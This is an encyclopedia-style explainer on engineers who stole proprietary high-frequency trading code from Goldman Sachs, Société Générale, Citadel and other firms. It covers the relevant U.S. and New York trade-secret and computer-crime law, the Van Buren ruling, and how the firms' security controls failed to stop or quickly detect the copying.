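# Theft of proprietary trading code by quantitative finance engineers

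## What trading code is and which laws protect it

Many banks, hedge funds and specialist trading firms do much of their trading with computer programs that they write themselves and keep secret. Theft of trading code occurs when an employee copies those programs, or the calculations inside them, and has no right to take them, usually before joining a rival firm. The subject drew wide attention after 2009, when Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer at the bank Goldman Sachs, and Samarth Agrawal, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, copied their employers' code and became the first prominent defendants. Prosecutors and employers have since brought further cases under federal and state laws, most of which legislators wrote for other purposes.

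### How the code makes money

High-frequency trading (HFT) is automated trading in which software makes and executes decisions in fractions of a second. One strategy suited to HFT is statistical arbitrage, in which a program looks for prices that have drifted from their usual historical relationship and bets that they will return to it.

Suppose that for months one share of an oil company, A, has cost about as much as two shares of another, B. A trades at $100.00 and B at $50.00. A pension fund then places a large order for A, which pushes its price to $100.10 while B stays at $50.00. A trading program calculates that A is now ten cents too expensive relative to B, so it sells 1,000 borrowed shares of A and buys 2,000 shares of B. A moment later A falls to $100.04 and B rises to $50.02, which restores the old ratio. The program closes both positions and gains $60 on A and $40 on B, or $100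 before costs. It would have made the same amount if the whole market had risen or fallen in the meantime, as long as the gap closed. If the gap had instead widened to twenty cents and the firm had closed its positions then, it would have lost $100.

That risk is why the strategy is called statistical, since the ratio between A and B usually holds but may not. The relation is firmer in index arbitrage, where one side of the trade is typically a fund or future that tracks an index and the other is the shares in that index. Agrawal's group at Société Générale did index arbitrage. In *United States v. Agrawal*, Judge Reena Raggi (2013) wrote that the bank had spent several million dollars over some years on the code for its two systems, ADP and DQS, and that their trades brought in more than $10 million a year from 2007 to 2009.

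Only the first program to trade on a gap of this kind profits from it, because prices are back in line by the time the next one arrives. Firms therefore compete on speed as well as prediction, and much of their code is there only to make trading faster.

### The parts of a trading system

The fullest descriptions of a trading system come from the litigation over Goldman Sachs's. In *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012), Chief Judge Dennis Jacobs of the federal appeals court in New York sorted the system's programs into market connectivity, algorithms and infrastructure.

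Connectivity programs process the data that exchanges send out and execute the firm's trades. One of Goldman's, the Order Book Builder, received data on all the orders placed with an exchange and arranged the orders into a "book" that the firm's other programs could read. In the invented example, the firm uses software like this to learn that somebody will pay $100.10 for A, and for how many shares.

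The algorithms decide what to trade, using current data and statistical analysis of past trades. They contain, for example, the rule that stock A should cost twice as much as stock B, the size of the price gap worth acting on, and the number of shares to trade. Goldman also had a library of theoretical fair values for stocks.

Infrastructure is the remaining software, which carries information between the other programs and monitors the system as it runs. The firm cannot trade safely without it. If the feed of B's price froze while A's kept moving, the algorithm would calculate a price gap that did not exist, and the monitoring software would have to catch the fault before the orders went out.

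In *United States v. Aleynikov*, the federal trial judge, Denise Cote (2010), used a simpler division taken from the indictment, between the algorithms and a "Platform" that fed them data and carried out their decisions. Aleynikov worked on the platform. A platform doesn't predict prices, but a new firm can't trade without one. Jacobs noted that a team of programmers usually needs years to develop an HFT system from scratch. Goldman acquired parts of its platform when it bought the Hull Trading Company in 1999 for about $500 million, and its programmers had rewritten and extended the code ever since.

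New York's highest court reviewed the evidence about this value in *People v. Aleynikov* (2018). Judge Fahey wrote that senior Goldman employees had told the jury that a start-up developer who could consult the connectivity and infrastructure code would have "the answer in the back of the book". These witnesses worked for the firm that had lost the code, so they may have overstated its value. But they claimed only that consulting the code would save time, which it could do even if the start-up never ran Goldman's software.

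### Data, signals, algorithms and source code

Market data are prices and orders. Exchanges supply them to every subscriber, so they are seldom secret, and they contain no advice about what to buy.

A trading signal, or alpha, is a calculation from market data that predicts a price movement. In the example, the signal is the price of A minus twice the price of B, and a reading of ten cents predicts that A will fall relative to B. In a 2011 complaint over code from the hedge fund Citadel, the Justice Department described alphas as the building blocks of the fund's algorithms. According to the complaint, researchers, many with doctorates in mathematics or physics, built statistical models of how investments move together, and the firm then turned those models into algorithms and the algorithms into source code.

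An algorithm is the full procedure, including which signals to combine, how large a gap to act on, and when to give up. A person can write it out in English. Source code is a program's instructions in the form people write and read. It contains the algorithm and much detail that an English description would omit.

A competitor does not need all of this. The formula for a good signal is useful to anyone who already has market data and a trading system. A file of the signal's past readings is less useful because it shows what the firm predicted but not how, though someone with a trading simulator could test strategies against it. An algorithm is useful without the code if programmers are available to reimplement it. Agrawal gave the programmers at Tower Research Capital, the New York hedge fund that was hiring him, handwritten descriptions of the system he wanted. Dominic Thuillier, who wrote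 Société Générale's code, recognized some of these notes as "pseudo code", a simplified version of the code in human language.

Whether source code can be used outside the firm varies from program to program. Many programs depend on others and will not run alone, though a competent reader can still learn their design. Goldman's Order Book Builder was an exception. Navin Kumar, the engineer who spent one and a half to two years creating it, testified that it did not depend on other Goldman code and would be easy to use outside the firm.

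### Who sees the code, and why firms keep it secret

Firms must give the employees who write and run their trading code access to it, but they differ in how much access they allow. At Société Générale, Agrawal began as a quantitative analyst, a specialist in the mathematics of trading, and had no access to the code. He devised "indicators" that others used to refine DQS. He gained access after he was promoted to trader in April 2009 and took charge of running the system each day. At Goldman, the programmers had the widest access. Aleynikov, one of twenty-five in his group, could open the source code of the entire HFT system, change it, test the result and merge it with his colleagues' work. After Yihao Pu, a quantitative engineer at Citadel, was sentenced, the Justice Department said the firm had let him open a folder of data about its alphas because his job was to help improve the fund's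 strategies.

A firm with a valuable invention often patents it or licenses it for a fee. A patent gives the owner an exclusive right for a limited period, but the owner must publish the method, and a rival that ran it on its own servers would be very hard to catch. Trading code also changes constantly, so the firm might replace the method before the patent was granted. If the firm licensed the code instead, every licensee would compete for the same profits. Prosecutors in Aleynikov's case told Cote they could prove that some HFT systems are for sale. Goldman never licensed its own, and Jacobs wrote that its enormous profits from the system "depended on no one else having it".

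Unlike a patent, trade secret law gives a firm no claim against a competitor who finds the same thing honestly. If another firm notices the link between A and B by studying public prices, it may trade on that link freely.

### What counts as a trade secret

The current federal definition of a trade secret is in section 1839(3) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, the title on crimes. All forms of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic or engineering information can qualify, including formulas, methods, programs and codes. The information may be "tangible or intangible" and stored in any way. Trading code easily meets this part of the definition, and so does a signal. The rest of the definition has three elements, which the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Trade Secret* treats separately.

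To count as secret, information must not be generally known to, or readily ascertainable through proper means by, another person who could profit from its disclosure or use. Until May 2016, the test referred to "the public" instead. The change matters for trading code because rival firms know a great deal about arbitrage programs and the public knows almost nothing. A technique that every HFT firm already uses might have passed the old test, read literally, but should fail the new one. A combination of familiar pieces can still qualify if the combination itself meets the definition.

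Information qualifies as a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Goldman required employees to sign confidentiality agreements and to assign to the firm any ideas they developed there, and it gave access to its source code only to people with a reason to use it. Prosecutors must prove that the owner took such measures, but they do not have to prove that the secret was never disclosed.

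The information must have independent economic value because others lack it. This value can be "actual or potential", so a strategy the firm has not yet traded on may qualify.

Section 1839 also defines improper means of obtaining a secret. These include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy, but not independent derivation or reverse engineering, which is working out how a thing was made by studying it.

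### The laws that prosecutors and employers use

The Economic Espionage Act (EEA) of 1996 makes trade-secret theft a federal crime, with two main offenses in the U.S. Code. Section 1832 covers commercial theft and carries up to ten years in prison. The secret must be connected with a product or service that someone uses, or means to use, in commerce between states or with other countries, a requirement that Congress broadened in December 2012. Section 1831 covers theft to benefit a foreign government and carries up to fifteen years.

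The National Stolen Property Act (NSPA) makes it a federal crime to move goods, wares, merchandise, securities or money worth $5,000 or more across state or national borders, knowing they were stolen. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the federal law against using a computer without authorization or in ways that exceed it.

New York has its own felony, unlawful use of secret scientific material, in section 165.07 of its Penal Law. A person commits it by making a tangible copy of such material with intent to appropriate its use, and without any right to do so. Legislators added the offense in 1967 because the state's larceny law did not cover someone who photographed a secret blueprint and left the original in place. *Larceny; definitions of terms* (New York State Senate, 2024) defines the material to include samples, cultures and micro-organisms, as well as any article that records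 a scientific or technical process, if the holder keeps it from others and gains an advantage over competitors by it. A county court held in 1986 that computer programs fit this definition, and Ronald Zweibel (2013) relied on that decision in *People v Aleynikov*, an early ruling in the state case. Courts have disagreed on whether copied code is also the kind of property that this law and the NSPA cover.

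The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a civil law, lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court for an injunction and damages. The judge may triple the damages if the taking was willful and malicious. The law applies only to misappropriation that took place at least partly on or after May 11, 2016, so the employers of Aleynikov and Agrawal could not use it.

### One act, two governments

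An engineer who copies trading code in Manhattan may break both federal and New York law in a single act. The Constitution forbids a second prosecution "for the same offence", but the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *Gamble v. United States* (2019) that breaking both federal and state law is two offenses, because the federal government and each state are separate sovereigns. Section 1838 of the Economic Espionage Act (EEA) also preserves other civil and criminal remedies for the misappropriation of trade secrets, including those under state law.

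New York gives defendants more protection against a second prosecution than the Constitution does. A section of its criminal procedure law, published by the New York State Senate as *Previous prosecution; when a bar to second prosecution* (2014), generally bars separate prosecutions for two offenses that arise from the same act, even when the first prosecution took place in another jurisdiction. One exception applies when a court elsewhere ended the first case because the evidence did not establish an element that the New York offense does not have.

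Aleynikov's state prosecution fell under this exception. The federal appeals court reversed his convictions in 2012, and the Manhattan district attorney charged him under state law the same year. He argued that the NSPA's requirement of stolen "goods" and New York's requirement of a "tangible reproduction" were the same element. The Appellate Division, First Department, rejected that argument in *People v Aleynikov* (2019) because the federal ruling concerned the code at the moment he took it, while the state offense concerned the copy he made on a server.

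## Permission to see code and permission to take it

The copy on that server came from Aleynikov, a programmer whom Goldman had trusted with its whole trading system. Neither he nor Agrawal, at Société Générale, had to break into anything to get the code. Their employers let them read it but forbade them to take it away. The firms relied on web filters, locked-down computers and signed agreements to enforce that rule, and all of these failed. Prosecutors then had to show that a man with permission to open a file had committed a crime by copying it.

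### Goldman Sachs, June 2009

Aleynikov joined Goldman in May 2007 as a vice president in its equities division, where his work included the system's link to NASDAQ. By 2009 he earned $400,000 a year, the highest pay in his group. That April he accepted an offer from Teza Technologies, a Chicago start-up whose founder had run high-frequency trading at Citadel. Teza wanted him to design its trading platform and, according to Fahey, would pay him $1.2 million a year.

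Teza had no trading software, no equipment and no connections to exchanges. In late May its founder emailed Aleynikov and several colleagues that he expected a working system within six months, though the work usually takes years. The founder later testified that he had not hired Aleynikov in the hope of getting Goldman's code, but conceded that he had offered him by far the highest salary of any programmer at the firm. The salary is weak evidence of such a hope, since Aleynikov was already the best-paid programmer in his group at Goldman. The deadline gave Aleynikov a reason to want the code whether or not anyone at Teza asked for it.

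Goldman did not let its programmers remove copies of source code from the firm's network. Programmers working from home logged in to their office desktops and viewed them in a window on their own screens, while the files stayed at Goldman. They could not email source code to themselves. Aleynikov had also agreed not to take the firm's proprietary information when he left or use it afterwards.

Goldman's security systems generally blocked websites where programmers store code, but the firm had overlooked one in Germany that offered free and paid storage. Aleynikov told an FBI agent that he had opened an account there because Goldman had not blocked the site, which suggests he knew the firm blocked others like it.

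At about 5:20 p.m. on June 5, 2009, his last day, just before his going-away party, he encrypted more than 500,000 lines of source code and sent them to the German server. Goldman later found two transfers from that evening, one of more than 13 megabytes and one of more than 4.5 megabytes. According to Jacobs, the files held a substantial part of the infrastructure code and some of the algorithms and connectivity programs. The algorithms included some that calculate the value of stock options, and the connectivity code included the Order Book Builder. He may also have uploaded code earlier. Rich (2018), writing on the patent-law site Patent Docs, dated one upload to June 1, but the jury in the state case could not agree on a charge about an earlier date.

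Aleynikov then tried to hide the copying from anyone who looked at his office computer. He deleted the encryption program and the record of the commands he had typed, and he changed the date on the short program that had gathered the files so that it seemed to be two years old. But he had not hidden his ownership of the German account, which he had opened under "saleyn", the username of his personal email.

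That evening and over the following days, Aleynikov downloaded the code to his home computer in New Jersey and copied some of it to other devices. On June 9 Teza opened an account on a website where companies can share code within a chosen group, and later that month Aleynikov uploaded trading software to it. Navin Kumar, who had designed the Order Book Builder, testified that this software had the same design and that he recognized about a dozen of his own design decisions in it. An analyst for the Manhattan district attorney compared the files with Goldman's and found only minor changes. Aleynikov had told the FBI that he had not shared Goldman's proprietary information with anyone.

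Goldman's information-security staff discovered the transfers in late June and traced them to his work computer. He had edited its command history, but the firm's network automatically kept copies. These showed the commands that had moved the data and the one he had used to delete them from his own record, and Goldman called the FBI.

On July 2 Aleynikov flew to Chicago for meetings at Teza, carrying parts of the Goldman code on a laptop and a flash drive. FBI agents arrested him at Newark airport when he flew back the next day, four weeks after the upload. He agreed to answer questions and described how he had moved the files. At first he said he had taken only open-source code, which anyone may download. After the agent's questions revealed that the FBI had his command history, he said he had taken more files than he intended.

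### Société Générale, June 2009 to April 2010

Agrawal started printing copies of code eight days after Aleynikov's last day at Goldman. He was in his mid-twenties and had a master's degree in financial engineering from Columbia University. His employer periodically required him to promise that he would not disclose its confidential information during or after his employment, and that he would return all papers when he left.

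Société Générale had stricter technical controls than Goldman in some respects. According to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Charges Former Societe Generale Trader with Stealing High-Frequency Trading* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, 2010), the bank gave employees access only to the units of code their jobs required, monitored its computers, and restricted electronic transfers outside the bank. It also prevented the high-frequency trading group's computers from making portable electronic copies.

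By early June 2009 Agrawal was looking for another job. A recruiter advised him to make clear to prospective employers that he had proprietary information. Less than a week later, on June 8, he met representatives of Tower Research Capital. He told them that he ran one of the bank's two index arbitrage strategies, understood it completely and could help Tower build a "very similar" system.

Agrawal got access to the code that Friday, when a Société Générale programmer, Richad Idris, followed a supervisor's instructions and copied the code for DQS, the system Agrawal ran, into a folder Agrawal could open. Idris also copied, by mistake, the code for three other systems, including ADP, which Agrawal was not authorized to see.

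On Saturday Agrawal came into the office, pasted parts of the DQS code into word-processing documents and printed more than a thousand pages. The computer blocked copying the code onto a disk but not printing it. A surveillance camera filmed him putting the pages into a backpack, which he took home to Jersey City. The following Tuesday he met Tower's partners again to discuss how to replicate the bank's strategies.

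Tower made its offer on July 10. Raggi described it as more than $500,000 in salary and bonuses, plus 20% of the profits from a copy of DQS and 10% of those from any copy of ADP. *Former Societe Generale Trader Found Guilty in Manhattan Federal Court of Stealing* (2010), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, reports that prosecutors at trial put the fixed part at $575,000. Tower was therefore offering Agrawal a share of the profits from copying a system that the bank had never authorized him to study.

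He accepted informally in August but told the bank nothing for three months, because he wanted more experience with its systems and expected a bonus in October. On August 31, September 2 and September 11 he printed hundreds more pages, mostly of ADP. Meanwhile, he kept meeting Tower's partners and assured them he could find out anything else he needed to know about the bank's systems. Someone from Tower recorded at least one of these meetings.

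On November 12, his last day in the office, Agrawal deleted the documents he had printed from and the code Idris had copied for him. He then took four sick days and resigned on November 17. A supervisor tried to persuade him to stay, telling him that his 2010 bonus would be "many multiples" of the $130,000 he had received for 2009. Agrawal replied that he eventually wanted to start his own trading firm in India. His contract barred him from working for a competitor during the paid leave that followed, but he continued to meet the programmers who were to build Tower's system and gave them his notes.

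### How the bank found out

The Reuters report *U.S. charges ex-SocGen man over HFT code theft* (McCool, 2010) quoted a bank spokesman who said that an internal investigation had uncovered the apparent misappropriation and that the bank had promptly told federal authorities. The spokesman did not say when the investigation began or what prompted it.

The bank probably learned of the printouts after November 17, because a supervisor who knew about them would hardly have offered Agrawal a larger bonus on or after that date. By the following spring the FBI was watching him. An agent used a device that records the numbers of a phone's incoming and outgoing calls, and counted 115 calls between Agrawal and six large financial firms from March 16 to April 7, 2010. The bank therefore seems to have taken between five and nine months from the first printing to find the theft.

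An undercover FBI agent also contacted Agrawal. According to Courthouse News's report on the complaint, the agent posed as a recruiter, and Agrawal said he had been interviewing with "most of the big names" in New York finance. Agents arrested him at home on April 19, 2010, the day he was due to start at Tower. They found thousands of pages of the bank's code in his apartment, carefully indexed and filed. He admitted he had printed the code and taken it home without telling his supervisors or getting their permission.

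### What the controls missed

Aleynikov's 500,000 lines of code would fill 10,000 pages at fifty lines to a page, several times what Agrawal printed on the first Saturday. Agrawal needed at least four visits to the printer over three months to remove two systems. But the two transfers that Goldman found from Aleynikov came to less than twenty megabytes when compressed, about as much as a handful of phone photographs. A firm that watches only for very large transfers could easily miss code of that size.

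Goldman found the copying in about three weeks, much sooner than Société Générale. The upload left a record on the network, and a security team traced it to one computer. Société Générale had records too. *Agrawal v. United States* (Pitman, 2017), a magistrate judge's report on Agrawal's later attempt to overturn his conviction, lists video recordings and computer logs of the copying, printing and removal among the trial evidence. These records helped convict Agrawal, but they did not stop him from returning to the printer on three more days. Both firms discovered the theft only after the employee had left and given his new employer something derived from the code.

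The two banks had different gaps in their controls. Goldman's filters blocked only listed sites, so programmers could still reach any site that nobody had listed. A filter that allowed only approved sites would have stopped this upload, but it would also have obstructed programmers who had good reasons to visit others. Société Générale had closed the electronic routes, but Agrawal could still use the printer while working alone on a Saturday. The bank had also decided that he should not see ADP, but keeping it from him depended on another employee copying the right files. The ADP code stayed in his folder for five months, until he deleted it himself.

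Better controls could have closed these gaps without changing what either man was allowed to read. But they could not have prevented all copying, because Aleynikov had to read a program to maintain it, and someone who can read code can reproduce at least some of it elsewhere. The most useful control in the Goldman case was the backup of Aleynikov's command history, which he failed to erase. Both cases ended in arrest, so they are poor evidence of how often firms fail to notice such copying.

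### Why the computer-crime charge failed

Federal prosecutors charged Aleynikov with theft of a trade secret, transport of stolen goods, and a violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The relevant part of the CFAA punishes a person who obtains information by using a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. The act defines exceeding authorized access as using permitted access to get or alter information that the person is "not entitled so to obtain or alter".

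Prosecutors conceded that Goldman had authorized Aleynikov to open the source code. They argued that he broke the law anyway because he opened it to help himself and Teza. His confidentiality agreement allowed him to use the firm's information "only for the purposes intended by Goldman Sachs", and those purposes did not include a rival's trading system. On this view, an employee's permission to use a computer covers only the uses his employer would approve.

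Several federal appeals courts had accepted arguments of this kind. The Seventh Circuit held in 2006 that an employee who acts against his employer ends the relationship that gave him access. The Fifth Circuit held in 2010 that authorization may include limits on how a person uses information, at least when he knows or should know that he is using his access to commit a crime. But the Ninth Circuit had decided in 2009 that a bad motive does not end an employee's permission to use a computer.

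Cote agreed with the Ninth Circuit and dismissed the charge in September 2010, before the trial. On her reading, a person acts without authorization if he has no permission to use the computer, and exceeds his authorization if he may use the computer but may not see the information he obtains. What he does with the information afterwards is "utterly distinct from whether the access was authorized in the first place". Aleynikov had permission to use the computer and to see the code, so he had neither acted without authorization nor exceeded it.

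The statute's history supported her. An earlier version had expressly covered people who used their access for purposes their authorization did not include. Congress removed those words in 1986 because, according to a Senate report, they could make the same access legitimate in some circumstances and criminal in others that were hard to tell apart. The prosecutors wanted the court to read the statute roughly as if those words were still there.

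Cote also objected that the prosecutors' reading would make the crime depend on what an employee was thinking. Suppose two Goldman programmers opened the same file, one to fix a fault and the other to copy it for Teza. Under the prosecutors' theory, only the second would have accessed the computer illegally, although both were entitled to open the file. The theory would also turn ordinary breaches of loyalty or confidentiality into federal crimes whenever they involved a computer.

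The prosecutors supported their broader reading by citing an earlier conviction from New York, that of Robert Morris, a graduate student who released a self-copying program, or worm, onto the internet in 1988. Morris had permission to use his university's computers, but the worm got into machines on which he had no account. Aleynikov, by contrast, never entered a part of Goldman's system that was closed to him.

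The government did not appeal the dismissal, so the federal appeals court in New York did not consider the question in his case. The court adopted the same narrow reading in 2015, in *United States v. Valle*, when it reversed the computer-crime conviction of a police officer who had looked up a woman in a police database for no official reason.

Employers can also sue under the CFAA, but the same limit applies. In *KCG Holdings, Inc. et al v. Khandekar* (2020), Judge Alison Nathan ordered a former employee of the trading firm KCG not to use or spread trade secrets that he had reviewed there without authorization. She also ordered him to pay the firm's legal and investigation costs, but she ruled for him on the firm's CFAA claim.

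### What Van Buren settled

The U.S. Supreme Court resolved the disagreement among the appeals courts in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had used his patrol-car computer to look up a license plate in a law-enforcement database for an acquaintance who had offered him about $5,000 and was secretly working with the FBI. His password was valid and he was entitled to search the database, but his department allowed searches only for police work.

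The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not violated the CFAA. Much of the dispute was over the word "so" in the phrase "not entitled so to obtain". The government took it to refer to the circumstances in which a person obtained the information, including his purpose. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, took it to refer back to the use of a computer that the person has permission to access. She concluded that a person exceeds authorized access when he enters parts of a computer that are off limits to him, such as particular files, folders or databases. If he may enter them, a bad reason for doing so does not make the entry a crime. Barrett warned that, on the government's reading, an employee who used a work computer to send a personal email or read the news against company policy could be a criminal.

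Justice Clarence Thomas dissented and compared computer access with permission to use other kinds of property. A parking valet may park a customer's car but may not take it for a joyride. The comparison fits the ordinary sense of permission well and closely matches Aleynikov's position at Goldman. Barrett answered that the CFAA's wording is narrower than that of property law.

*Van Buren* confirmed nationwide that the computer-crime charge against Aleynikov could not succeed. It would also protect Agrawal for opening the DQS code, which the bank had deliberately given him. The ADP code is a harder case because the bank had not authorized him to see it, but Idris's mistake had put it in a folder he could open. The Court did not decide whether only technical barriers make a file off limits or whether a contract or workplace policy can too. Agrawal may have exceeded his access by opening ADP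 if a policy is enough, but not if a technical barrier is required, since there was none in his way.

No court had to answer that question in his case, because prosecutors never charged him under the CFAA. The grand jury indicted him in May 2010, four months before a court dismissed Aleynikov's CFAA charge, so that ruling cannot explain why prosecutors left the charge out.

### Permission to make the copy

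The trade-secret charge fell under section 1832 of the Economic Espionage Act (EEA), which also contains the words "without authorization" but applies them to acts such as copying, downloading and sending a secret. Permission to read the code was therefore no defense, because Aleynikov and Agrawal also needed permission to copy it and take it away. New York's law on secret scientific material likewise applies to making the copy.

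At Agrawal's trial, Judge Jed Rakoff told the jury that such permission might have limits. An employer might let someone take a trade secret home to work on it for the employer's benefit. If the employee then began to use it for himself or somebody else, the removal would become unauthorized at that point. Rakoff thus let the jury consider Agrawal's purpose when deciding whether he had permission, which the CFAA does not allow.

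Agrawal claimed he had this kind of permission. He testified that a supervisor had asked him to work at home on a project to combine parts of DQS and ADP, and that he decided only later to use the code for himself and Tower. The head of the high-frequency trading group replied that such a project made no sense because the two systems were "totally distinct". Agrawal also undermined his own account by saying, under questioning by his own lawyer, that he had known it was wrong to copy and print the code, according to a Reuters story from the trial published in Business Recorder in November 2010. The jury convicted him after two hours.

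Aleynikov would have found it even harder to claim he had permission to take code home. Goldman already had an approved way to work from home that kept files on its own network, and he sent the code to Germany on his last day. He eventually won his federal appeal on other grounds, which concerned whether the code was "goods" and the trading system a "product" made for commerce.

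## How easily code left other firms

Aleynikov and Agrawal worked for large banks. The defendants in later cases mostly worked for hedge funds and specialist trading firms, some of which guarded their code more closely than the banks had.

An engineer can remove code easily if copying it takes little time and skill, no control hinders the copying, and the firm is slow to notice. A control is anything a firm uses to prevent or record copying, from a disabled port to a log of file transfers. Time to discovery runs from the first known copying to the day the firm noticed, since an arrest may come months later. Aleynikov took one evening to copy Goldman's code through a gap in a web filter, and the firm noticed about three weeks later.

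### Copying that took little effort

Prosecutors accused Jason Vuu and Glen Cressman, traders at the Manhattan office of the Dutch firm Flow Traders, of using their work email to send themselves trading strategies and valuation algorithms, according to Finextra's *Three charged over trading code theft*. Vuu also allegedly shared source code with a college friend, Simon Lu, through Dropbox. Lu had asked him in online chats whether he could get the data and suggested that they use it to start a company.

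Cressman allegedly emailed himself strategies twice in December 2012, according to Nextgov's *Former trading house staff accused of source-code-lifting* (2013). The Manhattan district attorney charged all three men in August 2013, so the firm noticed within about eight months. Flow Traders either had no block on such emails, like the one Goldman had in 2009, or had one that let these messages through. Lu's lawyer told the Associated Press (2013) that he believed Lu had never used the firm's source code. All three men had pleaded not guilty by June 2014, as InvestmentNews' *The new Wall Street insiders* reported.

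David Newman, a trader at WH Trading in Chicago, downloaded more than 400,000 files to USB drives over five months in late 2013 and early 2014, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chicago Trader Sentenced to a Year in Federal Prison*. The files contained all of the firm's proprietary code and trading software, and whatever controls the firm had did not stop him during those months. He set up his own trading firm, resigned in March 2014, and was later sentenced to a year and a day in prison and fined $100,000.

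Yihao Pu needed much less time at his first employer, a high-frequency trading firm in Red Bank, New Jersey, where he was a quantitative analyst. Prosecutors called the firm "Company A", and his lawyers, Flachsbart, Gurland and O'Brien, identified it as Tradeworx in *Yihao Ben Pu's Submission in Aid of Sentencing*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Sentencing Memorandum Concerning Defendant Yihao Pu* (2015) describes his preparations. In November 2009 he wrote on an anonymous blog that infrastructure was a main barrier to starting a trading firm. The following February he reminded himself in an electronic diary to review all of his employer's code, adding "Yes, read it all!"

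On March 25, 2010, the day before he resigned, Pu downloaded thousands of files and copied them to a personal hard drive. They included the entire source code for Tradeworx's trading strategy, as well as infrastructure code. The firm limited and monitored access to its network, but this did not prevent the copying. The chief financial officer also told Pu not to take any source code, and Pu promised not to.

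### Getting past a control

Pu joined Citadel in Chicago two months later. Citadel had disabled the USB ports on his computer, monitored its network for suspicious transfers, and told new employees that they could not use external drives. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, starting around November 11, 2010, Pu gave himself administrative control of his work computer and connected his own drives. He also encrypted the machine so that the IT staff could not see what he was doing.

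At Citadel, Yihao Pu took data about the firm's alphas, mainly the numbers they produced, but no trading source code. His friend Sahil Uppal, who had worked with him at Tradeworx and followed him to Citadel, gave him three more files without permission. Uppal had written the files, but they belonged to Citadel. Pu used the alpha data in a trading program at home and lost about $40,000, as Judge Ann Williams noted in the appeal over his sentence, *United States v. Yihao Pu* (Williams, 2016).

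The disabled ports made Pu work harder but did not stop him, because he could take control of the computer. The network monitoring also missed thousands of files on their way out. Citadel discovered him on August 25, 2011, more than nine months after he first got around its controls, because IT staff noticed how much data and how many programs he had under his user profile. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Citadel Employee Arrested for Theft of Financial Firm's Trade Secrets* (2011) reports that they found two virtual computers, programs that behave like separate machines, running inside his real one. A thief who used less of the firm's computing power might have escaped notice.

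When Citadel questioned him the next day, Pu said he had copied only academic papers and music. He and Uppal then moved his hard drives to a friend's apartment, and the friend later threw six of them into a canal. A diver recovered them, and one held source code that seemed to come from Pu's previous employer, Tradeworx. Nothing in the prosecutors' account suggests that Tradeworx had noticed the theft in the seventeen months since he left.

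Pu pleaded guilty to one trade-secret count for each employer and received three years in prison. A judge halved the term after his successful appeal, according to Law360's *Ex-Citadel Analyst's Prison Term Halved In Secrets Row*. Uppal received three years' probation for obstruction of justice, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer Analyst Sentenced To Three Years In Prison For Stealing Trade Secrets*.

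Prosecutors had also charged Pu with three counts under the CFAA. These charges had a better basis than the one against Aleynikov, since Pu had taken administrative control that Citadel had not given him. But he was already allowed to open the folder of alpha data, and the disabled ports only restricted his ability to remove data. Because he pleaded guilty to the other charges, no court had to decide whether getting around such a block is unauthorized access.

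Ke Xu, an analyst at G-Research, a London firm that develops trading strategies, went further. BloombergQuint's *The Triple Jeopardy of Ke Xu, a Chinese Hedge Fund Quant* describes tight office security and imposing nondisclosure agreements that showed the firm's staff their work was extremely valuable. Xu pleaded guilty to hacking into the computer systems of Trenchant, the company that operated G-Research, and reverse-engineering its trading algorithms. He therefore had to get past the firm's access restrictions and then do skilled work to reconstruct the algorithms.

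The analyst had expected a bonus of £1.1 million and was unhappy to get £400,000, according to Pinsent Masons' *Hedge fund analyst jailed for stealing lines of code*. He accepted a job in Hong Kong and deleted about 150,000 documents, and a security camera filmed him leaving the building with a large suitcase. Police arrested him in Hong Kong in August 2014, just over a week after he resigned. The firm therefore reacted quickly after he resigned, but he had already left the country.

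Trenchant prosecuted Xu itself, which English law allows. 3RB, the barristers' chambers that represented the company, reported that he received four years in prison and an order to hand over his computers for inspection and return every copy. He breached the order twice and received another eighteen months. Trenchant fought his deportation because it feared he would sell the material in China. Financial Advisor's *Hedge Fund Wins Bid To Block Quant Fraudster's Deportation* reported that the company won a ruling requiring him to surrender his passport until he disclosed what he had done with the material. According to *Hedge Fund Fraudster jailed for copying code* (2019), his lawyer said he was "relieved" to be deported to China after four and a half years in custody.

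### Engineers who feared for their jobs

In 2017, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged two engineers who were long-serving employees with no reported job offer from a rival. Zhengquan Zhang had spent seven years at KCG, the trading firm that later sued Khandekar. He was a supervisor who managed the source code for KCG's platform and algorithms, according to International Business Times UK's *Wall Street software engineer hacked colleagues*. Limiting access to people who needed the code would not have kept it from him.

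Prosecutors accused Zhang of taking code for trading models and platforms. He had installed malware, but KCG caught him only after he broke into colleagues' email accounts, and it might not have found the copying otherwise. IAPP's *Former IT worker hacked employer's computer to check job status* reported that he emailed a confession to a supervisor, writing that he had heard rumors of a takeover and feared for his job. This explains why he read the emails, but he did not say why he took the code.

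Dmitry Sazonov had worked for Susquehanna, an options trading firm, for thirteen years. When his supervisor resigned in February 2017, Sazonov thought he might lose his job and decided to take the software he had been working on, according to Enterprise Times' *Software engineer caught stealing code* (2017). Federal prosecutors alleged that he hid pieces of source code inside harmless-looking draft emails on his work computer.

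FBI agents arrested the engineer in the lobby of the firm's New York office in mid-April, so discovery took about ten weeks at most. Prosecutors charged him only with an attempt. He avoided prison, but a judge told him to repay what the firm had spent on its investigation (Brush, 2018, *Engineer Ducks Prison For Trying To Poach Trading Software*).

### How soon the firms found out

The hedge fund Two Sigma also discovered a theft before the employee had left. Kang Gao, an analyst, was about to join Citadel in Chicago when Two Sigma held his exit interview. American Banker's *Wall Street Techs Who Jump Ship Are Focus of Secrets Theft Cases* reports that he did not know the interview was being recorded for investigators from the Manhattan district attorney's office. He was jailed before he could start the new job. A grand jury indicted him on eleven felony counts, and he pleaded guilty to one,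 unlawful duplication of computer-related material. Reuters reported that he expected a ten-month sentence.

The table puts these thefts and alleged thefts in rough order of date.

| Firm | Year | Person and role | Material | General route | Time to discovery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tradeworx | Copied 2010 | Yihao Pu, analyst | Strategy and infrastructure code | Personal hard drive | About 17 months | Guilty plea, sentenced with the Citadel count |
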